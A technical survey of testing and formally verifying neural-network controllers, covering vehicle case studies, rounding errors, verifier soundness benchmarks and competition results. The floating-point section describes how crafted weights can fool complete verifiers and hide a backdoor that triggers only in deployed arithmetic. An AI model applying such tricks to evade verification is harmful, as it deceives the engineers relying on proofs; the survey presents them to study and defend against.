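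The first simulator used a bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one, and a model of how the tyres grip the ground. In this simulator, the network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. The few failures occurred even though the waypoints met a definition of feasibility that the team had analysed with a theorem prover.

The misses do not contradict the theorems. The network may have produced poor control commands, but the simulator's tyres can also slip, which the point vehicle in the proof cannot do. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. It is also unclear how close the vehicle had to come to count as arriving, because the paper uses a distance of 2ε in its proofs and ε in its description of training.

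Whether 99% is good enough depends on the length of the route. If the vehicle has an independent 99% chance of hitting each waypoint, it hits all 50 waypoints on a route about 61% of the time. A slight miss may be harmless, or it may leave the vehicle in a state from which the next waypoint is infeasible. The definition of a feasible path does not rule out such misses or their consequences.

### What the vehicle exposed

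The team then put an early network on the real MRZR, and three problems appeared.

The vehicle's controls were less responsive and less accurate than the simulated ones. The proof's model was even less realistic than the simulator, because its steering takes effect instantly. If the real steering took 0.3 s to respond, a vehicle moving at 5 m/s would travel 1.5 m in that time, more than four times the 0.34 m tolerance in the example above.

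The planner also requested infeasible waypoints. Nobody had verified the planner, so nothing guaranteed that it would meet its part of the contract. The team had trained the early network only on feasible waypoints, which worked well in simulation because the simulation included no others. On the vehicle, the network had to handle waypoints unlike any it had been trained on.

The third problem made the second one worse. The early definition of feasibility was too strict and excluded too many of the planner's waypoints, including some the vehicle could presumably have reached. The theorem held for every waypoint the definition accepted, but the planner kept producing others. Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition, proved the theorems again and retrained the controllers.

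They suspect that the relaxed definition is still too strict. During training, a second network, called the critic, learns to predict how well the controller will do from each state, and it predicted success from some states that the formal definition excludes. They conjecture that they could shrink the forbidden zones slightly, but had not managed to prove it.

To deal with the unresponsive controls, they trained a new network in a more detailed simulator, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had calibrated to the MRZR. The evidence from the real vehicle is encouraging but limited, and the study gives no counts of successes or failures on it. The Army's evaluators reported that the network kept closer to the planned path than the old program and drove more consistently, and that the planner got stuck less often. They compared the network to a student driver, saying that it sometimes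 accelerated too aggressively and did not feel sufficiently in control at high speed.

The team lost the protection of its verified monitor when it changed simulators. The monitor had worked in the first simulator, whose instant steering resembled the proof's model. The real vehicle did not match that model closely enough, so the monitor's approval of a command no longer guaranteed anything about the vehicle's behavior. The network that drove the MRZR well therefore had no proof or verified monitor. Kopylov and colleagues would like to prove similar theorems for models with several wheels, friction, delays and uneven ground, but they doubt that their largely manual approach can handle them.

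### A racing car that steers by lidar

Unlike the MRZR proof, which left the network out, the proof in a study of a small racing car included the network, its sensor and the car, but the car still crashed. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, worked with the F1/10, a one-tenth-scale car, in a corridor with right-angled turns. The car's only sensor was a lidar, which measures how far each of its laser rays travels before hitting something. The network turned these distances into a steering angle of up to 15° either way, ten times a second. A constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

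A proof about this loop needs an equation for what the lidar measures. Ivanov and colleagues used plain geometry. If a wall is at distance d, a ray that leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to that wall measures

d / cos φ.

With d = 1 m, a ray pointing straight at the wall measures 1 m, and a ray at 75° measures 3.86 m. This formula is hard for a verifier to handle. If the car's heading is uncertain by 1°, the 75° ray may measure 4.13 m, a change of 27 cm, while the straight ray changes by less than a millimetre. If the car's position is uncertain, a ray might also hit either of two walls, and the verifier then has to analyze both cases.

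The real lidar has 1,081 rays, but the team trained twelve networks that used only 21, with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. They trained half with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and half with TD3, an improved version of it. They then used the verifier Verisig to try to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, long enough to take the first turn. They cut the strip into pieces 2 or 5 mm wide, and Verisig completed the proof for ten of the twelve networks. The other two proofs did not finish. With 41 rays, Verisig verified a small network for all but 2 of the 100 starting pieces. With 61 rays, it did not finish the proof for either of the two networks they tried.

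They then tested all twelve networks on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each network drove ten 7 s runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten more in the unmodified corridor. The table shows the total crashes.

| Networks | Crashes, reflective surfaces covered | Crashes, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Four verified, DDPG | 5 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
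| Six verified, TD3 | 5 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Two unverified, DDPG | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All twelve | 11 of 120 | 48 of 120 |

The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs in the covered corridor and 36 of 100 in the unmodified one. One of them crashed in all ten of its unmodified runs. (For one verified TD3 network, the published study lists five safe runs in the unmodified corridor. The preprint, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, lists nine, which would reduce the total from 48 to 44.)

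In the covered corridor, the two unverified networks did just as well as the verified ones, with one crash in 20 runs. The trials there show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections, but not that verified networks were safer. Ivanov and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving in that corridor. In the unmodified corridor, the verified networks look better overall only because six of them were trained with TD3. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones crashed in 65% of runs and the unverified ones in 60%.

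Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to its inputs, and therefore more likely to fail on the car. The three networks that needed 2 mm pieces crashed in 18 of 30 unmodified runs, against 18 of 70 for the seven that passed with 5 mm pieces. But the training algorithm could explain most of the difference, because all three were trained with DDPG, and the one DDPG network that passed with 5 mm pieces crashed in eight of its ten runs.

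### Missing lidar rays

When a laser ray hits a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away instead of returning to the lidar. The lidar then detects nothing there, and the network's input shows an open gap where the corridor has a wall. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in both settings to such faults, since covering the surfaces did not eliminate all the faults.

The researchers had checked the lidar model before the trials. With the car standing still in a known position, over 90% of the rays that were not reflected came within 5 cm of the model's prediction. This is a good result for the geometry, but it excludes the reflected rays, which later caused the crashes.

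The team also reproduced the fault in simulation by removing five rays at random around the corner and running four of the networks again. The networks drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these runs. On the real car, in the unmodified corridor, the same four had managed 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs out of ten. The ranking is nearly the same, so missing rays plausibly explain most of the difference between networks. The team then tried to train a network to withstand missing rays, but the algorithms they used failed, probably because losing a ray changes a measurement by metres, far more than ordinary noise does.

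In the later study *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded runs of the real car to train a network that predicts which rays will go missing at each position and heading. They placed a second network, a denoiser, in front of one of the old controllers to fill in the gaps. They then used Verisig to prove that, even with the predicted faults, the denoiser and controller together take the turn safely from the same 20 cm strip.

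This proof depends on the learned fault model. The version in the proof got every ray of a scan right in 87% of cases, and even a single wrong ray can change the steering considerably. Larger versions reached 98% and 100%, but a larger network is harder to verify. All three scores come from the training data, because there were too few runs to set any aside for testing. Waite and colleagues also simulated four controllers with the fault model and without the denoiser. The controllers drove safely in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of simulated runs, compared with 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% on the real car. The simulation separated the bad controller from the good ones, but it somewhat overestimated the safety of all four. The study did not test the denoiser on the car, so whether it prevents the crashes is still unknown.

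### A navigation network without a proof

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) does not report a verified network, despite its title. Bukhari and colleagues trained a network on 385 images to find the centre of a track built from Lego road plates in pictures from a small robot's camera. The network had about 234,000 parameters. They wanted to prove local robustness, meaning that the predicted centre moves only slightly if every pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount.

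None of the verification tools proved the property. One leading verifier, at least unmodified, did not suit a network that outputs coordinates. Of four others, one returned "unknown", two did not support the network's structure and one stopped with an error. A sixth tool computed bounds on the output. For pixel changes of 0.001 on the normalised scale, it placed the horizontal coordinate of the track's centre between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. For changes of 0.01, the bounds covered the entire image.

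Those bounds are much too loose to decide whether the network is robust. Bukhari and colleagues also trained a version with the robustness requirement built in. It met the requirement far more often in tests, but its computed bounds were no tighter. The study reports no driving results or closed-loop analysis, so it shows how hard such a network is to verify but not how safely the robot drives.

### Four causes

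The failures on the two vehicles and the gaps in the theorems have four different causes, which require different tests. A simulator built on the same model as the proof can reveal only some of these causes.

| Cause | Example | Could a simulator with the proof's model show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plant model | MRZR responds more slowly than modelled | No |
| Wrong sensor model | Lidar rays vanish at shiny surfaces | No |
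| Broken assumption about inputs | Planner requests infeasible waypoints | Yes, with the real planner attached |
| Property too weak to express success | A parked vehicle counts as safe | Yes, if each run has a deadline for arriving |

The first simulator and the proof both used a plant model that wrongly assumed instant steering, so more simulated runs would not have revealed the MRZR's slow controls. Agreement between a proof and a simulator is weak evidence when both rest on the same assumption. Comparing the machine's recorded motion after each command with the motion the equations predict reveals this kind of error.

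The racing car's proof relied on a wrong sensor model. It assumed that each ray measures the distance to a wall, which was often false in the unmodified corridor, so the theorem did not apply there. The car would still have crashed even if its equations of motion had been perfect. Tests for this cause have to include the conditions in which the sensor fails. The check on the stationary car missed the problem because it only included rays that came back.

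The MRZR's planner broke the proof's assumption that its input waypoints would be feasible, and a more accurate vehicle model would not have fixed this. Either the planner has to produce only feasible waypoints or the theorem has to cover more of them. The team extended the theorem's coverage by relaxing the definition of a feasible waypoint.

Assumptions can also hide a fault in the controller. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, give the example of a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. No controller can cope with an obstacle that appears directly in front of the bumper, so the model assumes that obstacles appear far enough away for the car to stop. In a flawed version of the model, the obstacle gets a new position in every control round. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop,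 so the obstacle is at least 40 m ahead. If the car drives on for a second without braking, the next round puts the obstacle at least 40 m ahead again, so a car that keeps going at 20 m/s never reaches it.

A faulty controller can pass a proof in this way. It can also pass if the assumptions are so restrictive that the car only brakes, because the controller then has no dangerous decision to make. Selvaraj and colleagues derive conditions on the invariant that make the proof fail in both situations. These conditions cover only these two modelling errors, so they could not have detected a shiny wall.

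Some properties are too weak to express success. The MRZR could satisfy its safety property by staying parked, whereas the racing car could not because its throttle was constant. The MRZR's theorems also left out the network. Local robustness is an even weaker property. A network that outputs the same point for every image is perfectly robust, but it would steer the robot off the track at the first bend.

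Closing this gap for the MRZR would require proving that the trained network gets the vehicle to its waypoints within a time limit, a property like the one for the small navigation robot in the verification competition. The proof would rule out missed waypoints in the model, but if the model treated steering as instant, the proof would not account for steering delay.

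## Rounding errors, time steps and software bugs in both methods

A proof or a simulation can be wrong even when its model describes the machine perfectly, because computers round numbers, simulators advance time in steps, and both verification and simulation software contain bugs.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most proofs about networks treat weights and sums as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, about 16 decimal ones. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only every second whole number, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶, and the order of a sum matters:

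(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

The software that runs a network may add up a neuron's weighted inputs in any order. *TAO* (2025), which presents a way to check a network's results across machines, notes that parallel sums, merged operations and task scheduling can change the outcome.

Rounding normally has a tiny effect on a controller with continuous outputs. If it changes each command by at most one millionth, the plant that halves x still settles within two millionths of zero. Even in a loop that multiplies deviations by 1.1 at every step, such errors grow to only about 0.003 after sixty steps. A verifier can allow for them by slightly widening the range of commands.

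When a network chooses between options, a rounding error can change its choice if the top two score almost equally. The highway network, for example, chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The deployed car may accelerate in a situation where it brakes in the proof, so the verifier has to treat both commands as possible when their scores are that close.

### Proved networks that fail

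Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a network misclassifies although a verifier had ruled this out. They used MIPVerify, which turns the question into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They dimmed each image until the network only just passed MIPVerify's robustness check. They then used MIPVerify to find the most dangerous permitted change to the dimmed image, and added random noise of about two ten-millionths per pixel.

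They tried this on 64 images, half of them handwritten digits and half small colour photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. This happened in 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds less accurately, and in 50 of the 256 that used the other four methods.

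The search deliberately targeted images at the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so 82 in 320 does not estimate the failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the dimmed ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin, but Jia and Rinard still made it give a wrong result with a network they built for the purpose.

Rounding inside the verifier can cause worse errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network with one input between 0 and 1 and a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, for a huge weight ω. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds it earlier gets 0 and so misses a range of inputs that the network puts in the other class. They tested MIPVerify with three different solvers on 8,500 settings of the network, with ω between 2⁵⁴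 and 2⁷⁰, and every answer was wrong.

An inspector would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers, where the individual weights average about 6.5 or 2.1. At ω = 2⁵⁴, these networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of cases, and at larger ω they fooled it in every case. The same trick can hide a backdoor in an ordinary network. Their defence is to change all the weights very slightly before verification, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel. They expect other numerical attacks to get around it.

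Verifiers that propagate bounds don't depend on such a solver, and well-designed ones round every bound outwards. They can still reach a wrong conclusion if they analyse the network in exact arithmetic while the vehicle runs it in rounded arithmetic. A neuron that sums 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ outputs 0 or 1 depending on the order in which the machine adds them, and an attacker can design the rest of the network to misbehave only when that neuron outputs 0. The sum is always 1 in exact arithmetic, so even a correct proof about the exact network misses the misbehaviour. Simulation on a developer's computer can also miss it if the vehicle's processor adds the numbers in a different order.

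Nobody trains weights like these by accident, so the attacks matter mainly to a team that receives its network from somebody else. The ordinary near-boundary errors affect everyone, and Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- Prove the property with a little room to spare, for example for pixel changes of 0.1, and claim it only up to 0.09999. This is easy, but they warn that it guarantees nothing, because some networks magnify rounding errors.
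- Round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and include the network's own rounding in the bounds. The proof then holds only for the way of computing the network that it assumed.
- Restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. Every exact sum is then a multiple of a known number, and if the error is less than half that number, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it. Methods for training such networks are less developed.

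Verifiers have adopted outward rounding to some extent. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition for network verifiers, accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) address proofs about the rounded computation itself.

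### Testing the verifiers

A programming error can also make a verifier report a false proof. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported every property in a set of image-recognition problems as proved. No competing tool could refute any of them, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as the reason for building test problems whose answers are known in advance.

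Zhou and colleagues test verifiers on problems with planted counterexamples. They choose a random point near a training example, then train the network to misclassify it by a small margin and to correctly classify every nearby point that a standard search for counterexamples finds. Verifiers usually run such a search first, so an easy counterexample would end the test before the proof began. They then use a stronger search to discard problems whose counterexample is still too easy to find. They planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and found bugs in three leading tools: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

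In the 2025 competition, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports, every problem in this benchmark had a counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 problems, only some of them designed to hide one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results:

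| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

CORA found none of the counterexamples, but it reported no false proofs, which is what soundness requires. α,β-CROWN received a penalty even though its team had proposed the benchmark.

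The organisers penalise a tool for a false proof or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample, and the published penalty counts do not separate the two kinds of error. Across the main track, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. Agate had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, mostly on one benchmark of sentence classifiers.

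A tool can avoid penalties and still be unsound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the network's extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if none of the outputs it finds breaks the property. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound, but the organisers credited 204 of them as proofs and gave SobolBox only two penalties.

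Rounding also complicates competition scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of standard software. The input had to meet its limits exactly, but if the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points. The organisers did not count such a result against another tool's proof.

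The tool ACT includes a different kind of test, which runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every intermediate value lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A single value outside its bounds exposes a bug, even if the property is true.

### Certificates that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by replaying it, but they have to trust a verifier that reports only that a property is proved. A proof certificate records the verifier's argument so that a small, separate program can check it. This checker is much shorter than the verifier, so people can review its code thoroughly.

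For a ReLU network, the certificate consists of splits and multipliers. Take the claim that the plant that halves x never moves from [−1, 1] to a state above 0.6. A counterexample would be an x in that range whose next state y is more than 0.6. The certificate splits the range at zero, so that each ReLU is linear on either side and y = 0.5x, and supplies the multiplier 0.5 for each half. On the right half, multiplying x ≤ 1 by 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5, which contradicts y > 0.6. On the left half, multiplying x ≤ 0 by 0.5 gives y ≤ 0, which also contradicts it. The checker confirms that the two halves cover the range and does the arithmetic in exact fractions. Whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, some list of multipliers proves it. A verifier may need hours to find the splits and multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

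The certificate needs an entry for every piece that the verifier could not cut further, so a proof with a million such pieces needs at least a million entries. Exact fractions also get long, because a product of thirty double-precision numbers can need about 1,600 binary digits. For a closed loop, the certificate must justify every bound on the plant as well. It applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

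Zhou and colleagues note that some verifiers produce certificates, but that each method is tied to a particular verifier and cannot test the others. The competition does not yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call them a longer-term goal. Developers at Stony Brook University had the AI tool Claude Code write the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck received no penalties, but certificates would be especially useful for code that people did not write themselves, because they would make it possible to check the proofs without trusting the program.

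### When the simulator breaks its own equations

Each time step of a simulation adds an error, and its size depends on the rule that computes the next state. The simplest rule, forward Euler, assumes that the rates of change at the start of a step hold until its end. For an undamped oscillator, x″ = −x, with position x and speed v, a step of length h gives

next x = x + hv,  next v = v − hx.

Squaring and adding shows that every step multiplies x² + v² by 1 + h², whereas the true motion keeps x² + v² constant. With h = 0.1, the amplitude grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, so after 100 steps it is 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, times its true value.

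Suppose the oscillator starts at rest at x = 1, and the specification requires |x| ≤ 1.5. The true position stays within [−1, 1], but the simulated position passes −1.5 at step 92 and reaches −1.60 at step 95, so a falsification tool would report a false counterexample. The table shows the simulated amplitude after 10 s for several rules.

| Rule | Step | Amplitude after 10 s (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
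| Forward Euler | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| Forward Euler | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| Forward Euler | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Backward Euler | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 0.1 | 1.00 |

Fourth-order Runge–Kutta combines four estimates of the rates in each step, and its error here is below one millionth. Backward Euler uses the rates at the end of the step, which damps the motion and can hide a real violation. If the oscillator starts at x = 0 with speed 1, its true position peaks at 1 and exceeds a limit of 0.95, but the position simulated with backward Euler never gets above 0.93.

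Halving forward Euler's step removes the false violation within the first 10 s, but by 20 s the amplitude is again about 1.65. A practical test is to repeat a failing run with a much smaller step and check whether it still fails. In the highway study, some crashes that seemed to contradict the braking theorem disappeared when the runs were repeated this way.

A simulator can also miss a violation if it checks values too rarely, even when the values are accurate. Suppose x = sin t must stay at or below 0.999 and the simulator checks it every 0.5 s. The values are 0.997 at 1.5 s and 0.909 at 2 s, so the run passes even though x exceeds the limit for about 0.09 s around its peak between those checks.

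If the acceleration never exceeds M, then between two checks a time h apart, x can rise above the higher of the two values by at most Mh²/8. Here M is 1, so the simulator can miss a rise of at most about 0.03. A run whose checked values all stay below 0.967 is therefore certainly safe throughout, but a run that reaches 0.997 needs more frequent checks.

### Enclosing a single run

Validated simulation computes a series of boxes guaranteed to contain one run, instead of a list of approximate points. It uses the same kind of set calculation as a reachable-set proof but starts from a single state, so the boxes stay much smaller.

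If the oscillator is at x = 1 and v = 0 and the step is 0.1 s, the tool starts with a trial box that might contain the whole step, such as x in [0.98, 1.01] and v in [−0.11, 0.01]. Over 0.1 s, the rates of change in that box could take x only to values in [0.989, 1.001] and v only to values in [−0.101, 0]. Both ranges lie inside the box, so a standard theorem guarantees that the true run stays in the box for the whole step.

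The tool can now bound the error. At the end of the step, x is 1 + 0.1 × 0 plus half of 0.1² times the acceleration at some moment during the step. The acceleration is −x, which lies between −1.01 and −0.98, so

x(0.1) lies in [0.99495, 0.9951].

This interval contains the true value, about 0.99500. A similar calculation puts v in [−0.10005, −0.09945], and the next step starts from the small box formed by the two intervals. The tool rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the box also covers the tool's own rounding errors. When the network issues a command, the tool passes the box through the network with the same outward rounding. Near a tie between two commands, it has to follow both.

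A reported collision is certain for the model if the entire box lies inside the obstacle at some moment, and a missed goal is certain if the entire box lies outside the goal at the deadline. The false violation under forward Euler could not pass this test, because every valid box contains the true position, which never goes beyond 1. If a box only partly overlaps the obstacle, the result is undecided, and the tool can try again with smaller steps or a more accurate formula. CORA checks its failing runs for the same purpose before it reports a violation.

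## Running simulation and proof in one procedure

Current verification tools use both methods on the same problem. They first simulate the closed loop from several starting states and look for a run that violates the specification. If they find one, they compute boxes guaranteed to contain the true trajectory, to rule out rounding or a coarse time step as the cause of the violation. If they find none, they try to prove that the specification holds for the whole box of starting states.

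Searching for a failing run before attempting a proof saves time. A false specification has no proof, so a verifier that skipped the search would keep cutting the start box into smaller pieces until its time ran out, then return "unknown". A search can often disprove the specification in seconds by finding a failing run. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition for closed loops, no refutation took longer than 7 s, while the slowest proof took almost an hour.

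The tools search for a failing run in different ways. CORA simulates random runs and, if one fails, encloses it; on most benchmarks it does all of this automatically. JuliaReach's developers pick a promising starting point themselves, and the tool encloses the run from there. CROWN-Reach samples starting points and reports a failing run as an ordinary simulation, apparently without enclosing it. The competition report describes no search stage for immrax, though its developers did simulate one failing run.

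Refuting a specification and proving it differ most when it has no time limit. Schilling and Zimmermann consider plants simple enough to calculate exactly, such as those that switch between several linear rules. A procedure can compute which states are reachable after one step, two steps and so on, and check each set for forbidden states. It eventually finds a failing run if one exists, but otherwise it runs for ever. The competition's specifications all have time limits, so this particular obstacle does not arise there.

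### Four tools on twelve benchmarks

The table gives verdicts and times in seconds for ten of the twelve benchmarks. A dash means the tool's developers list no result. The immrax results are for a slightly different loop, in which the network updates its command continuously.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 | proved, 0.1 |
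| Unicycle model of a car | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | proved, 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 | fails, 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | proved, 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | fails, 5.6 | fails, 1.2 | fails, 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | fails, 6.8 | fails, 6.1 | fails, 1.9 | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | proved, 7.2 | disputed |
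| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | unknown | – |
| Navigation, standard network | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | no proof | – |
| Navigation, robust network | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 | proved, 33 |
| CartPole | proved for a smaller box, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

The benchmark that CROWN-Reach's developers list as "Balancing" is presumably CartPole. On the eleventh benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight, every tool proved every variant it tried. The twelfth, which concerns aircraft, is explained separately below.

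The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, twelve inputs and nine outputs. Even so, the verdicts have hardly changed since the previous year's round on the same benchmarks, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The main improvement in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for the "less robust" double pendulum after its developers rewrote the code for Taylor models.

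Oddly, the double-pendulum controller labelled "more robust" is the one that fails. Each of the two controllers has to keep two angles and two angular speeds within limits, starting from values between 1.0 and 1.3. The "more robust" controller breaks a limit within eighteen control periods (0.36 s) when all four values start at 1.3. Two tools proved that the "less robust" controller never breaks its limits.

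But the two controllers have to pass different tests. The "more robust" one must keep all four values between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s, whereas the other must keep them between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. A start at 1.3 is 0.2 below the first upper limit and 0.7 below the second. The results therefore don't show which controller is better. Comparing them would require running both against the same limits.

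The airplane also fails from the top corner of its start box, where every varying number has its largest value. A box with four varying numbers has 16 corners and one with six has 64, few enough for a search to try them all before sampling at random. Testing the corners and a few hundred random starts can still miss a failure in the middle of the box.

### Clean simulations without a proof

Every simulation that JuliaReach's developers ran of the quadrotor, a drone with twelve state variables, met the specification, but the tool could not prove it. In about 10 s, JuliaReach did prove the specification for a smaller box of initial states, a hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions that vary and so a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved the specification for the full box in 33 s, confirming what the simulations had suggested. CROWN-Reach also proved it, after splitting the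 full box into 1,024 pieces.

An engineer using only JuliaReach could not have known this. When one verifier returns "unknown", trying a second takes little effort and may help, since the tools lose precision in different places. The outcome also depends on how the problem is formulated. In the tests of CLIPPER, which advanced the plants in fixed time steps, neither CORA nor CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor.

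For spacecraft docking, no tool has settled the question. A small spacecraft approaches another one and must slow down as it gets closer. Over 40 s, its speed must never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. CORA's developers report that the simulated runs look stable while the computed set grows out of control. JuliaReach's developers had the same experience. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, the only one in the competition with a nonlinear limit.

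The start box may be a second reason. The spacecraft can start as close as 99 m from its target at 0.396 m/s, which is only about 0.007 m/s below the speed limit at that distance. If it coasted towards the target, it would break the limit in roughly ten seconds. A verifier can therefore overestimate the set of reachable states only very slightly, and a controller that responds even slightly too slowly would fail.

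JuliaReach proved docking for starting velocities up to half as large. The fastest start in that smaller box is 0.198 m/s, which is below the limit at any distance. The proof is correct, but it covers only starts that gave little cause for concern. The question remains open for faster starts, and a simulation search would be most useful among the faster starts that are also close.

In the CartPole benchmark, a cart has to balance a pole and, from 8 s to 10 s, keep its position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular speed within 0.001 of zero. The network issues a command every 0.02 s, so a proof has to follow 500 control periods, compared with 30 for the navigation robot. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent commands make the computed sets too loose. CORA's table marks the benchmark as proved but adds an asterisk because the proof covers only a box with 40% of the original width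 in each of four directions, or 2.6% of the original volume.

Simulation can also help an engineer set up the proof. On the unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach's developers saw in simulations that the car reaches its goal only at the last moment, so they checked the reachable set at exactly 10 s instead of the larger set that covers the whole final time interval, and split the box of initial states into 21 pieces. With those settings, the proof took 7 s.

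### Different verdicts for different loops

The single pendulum meets its specification when the network holds each command between updates but violates it when the network updates continuously. This is why immrax's result differs from the others in the table.

A controller can do better when it updates its command less often, as a simpler loop shows. Suppose a deviation x changes at the rate u, the controller commands u = −4x, and x must fall from 1 to at most 0.12 within 0.5 s. With continuous updates, x falls only to e⁻², or about 0.135. If the controller instead holds each command for 0.05 s, every period multiplies x by 0.8, so after ten periods x is about 0.107 and meets the target. The held command is stronger than an up-to-date one because it is based on the deviation at the start of the period, when x was larger. The same effect may explain the pendulum result, though Sasaki and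 colleagues give no reason for the difference.

Holding commands can also make a loop unstable, so neither version of a loop is the cautious choice for all controllers. If the same controller held each command for 0.6 s, every period would multiply x by −1.4, and the deviation would grow without limit.

The 2026 results for attitude control are inconsistent. The results table lists immrax as having refuted the specification in 0.9 s, but the accompanying text states that immrax proved it, and shows a reachable set. The closing discussion supports the table, since it names attitude control as a benchmark on which continuous feedback changed the verdict, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had reported the same disagreement in 2025. However, the 2026 text describes a failing run only for the pendulum, not for attitude control. Until someone publishes an initial state from which anyone can reproduce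 a failure, immrax's verdict on this benchmark is best left out of any comparison.

The loop can also change through a pilot's choices, as in the aircraft benchmark. Nine small networks advise the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond to most advisories with any of three accelerations. The specification requires a safe distance for every sequence of choices. No tool handled all the choices in the reported results, which assume that the pilot either always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

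| Starting climb rate (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved | proved |
| −22.5 | proved | fails |
| −25.5 | fails | fails |
| −28.5 | fails | fails |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and JuliaReach, which tried only the middle acceleration, agrees with them on those four. A failing run under either assumption refutes the full specification, because a real pilot is allowed to make those choices, but a proof covers only pilots who behave as assumed, as the second row of the table shows. The full specification remains unproved even at −19.5 ft/s, because the acceleration that looks worst in one second may lead to a better advisory in the next, so some mixture of choices could be more dangerous.

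### Turning failures into training data

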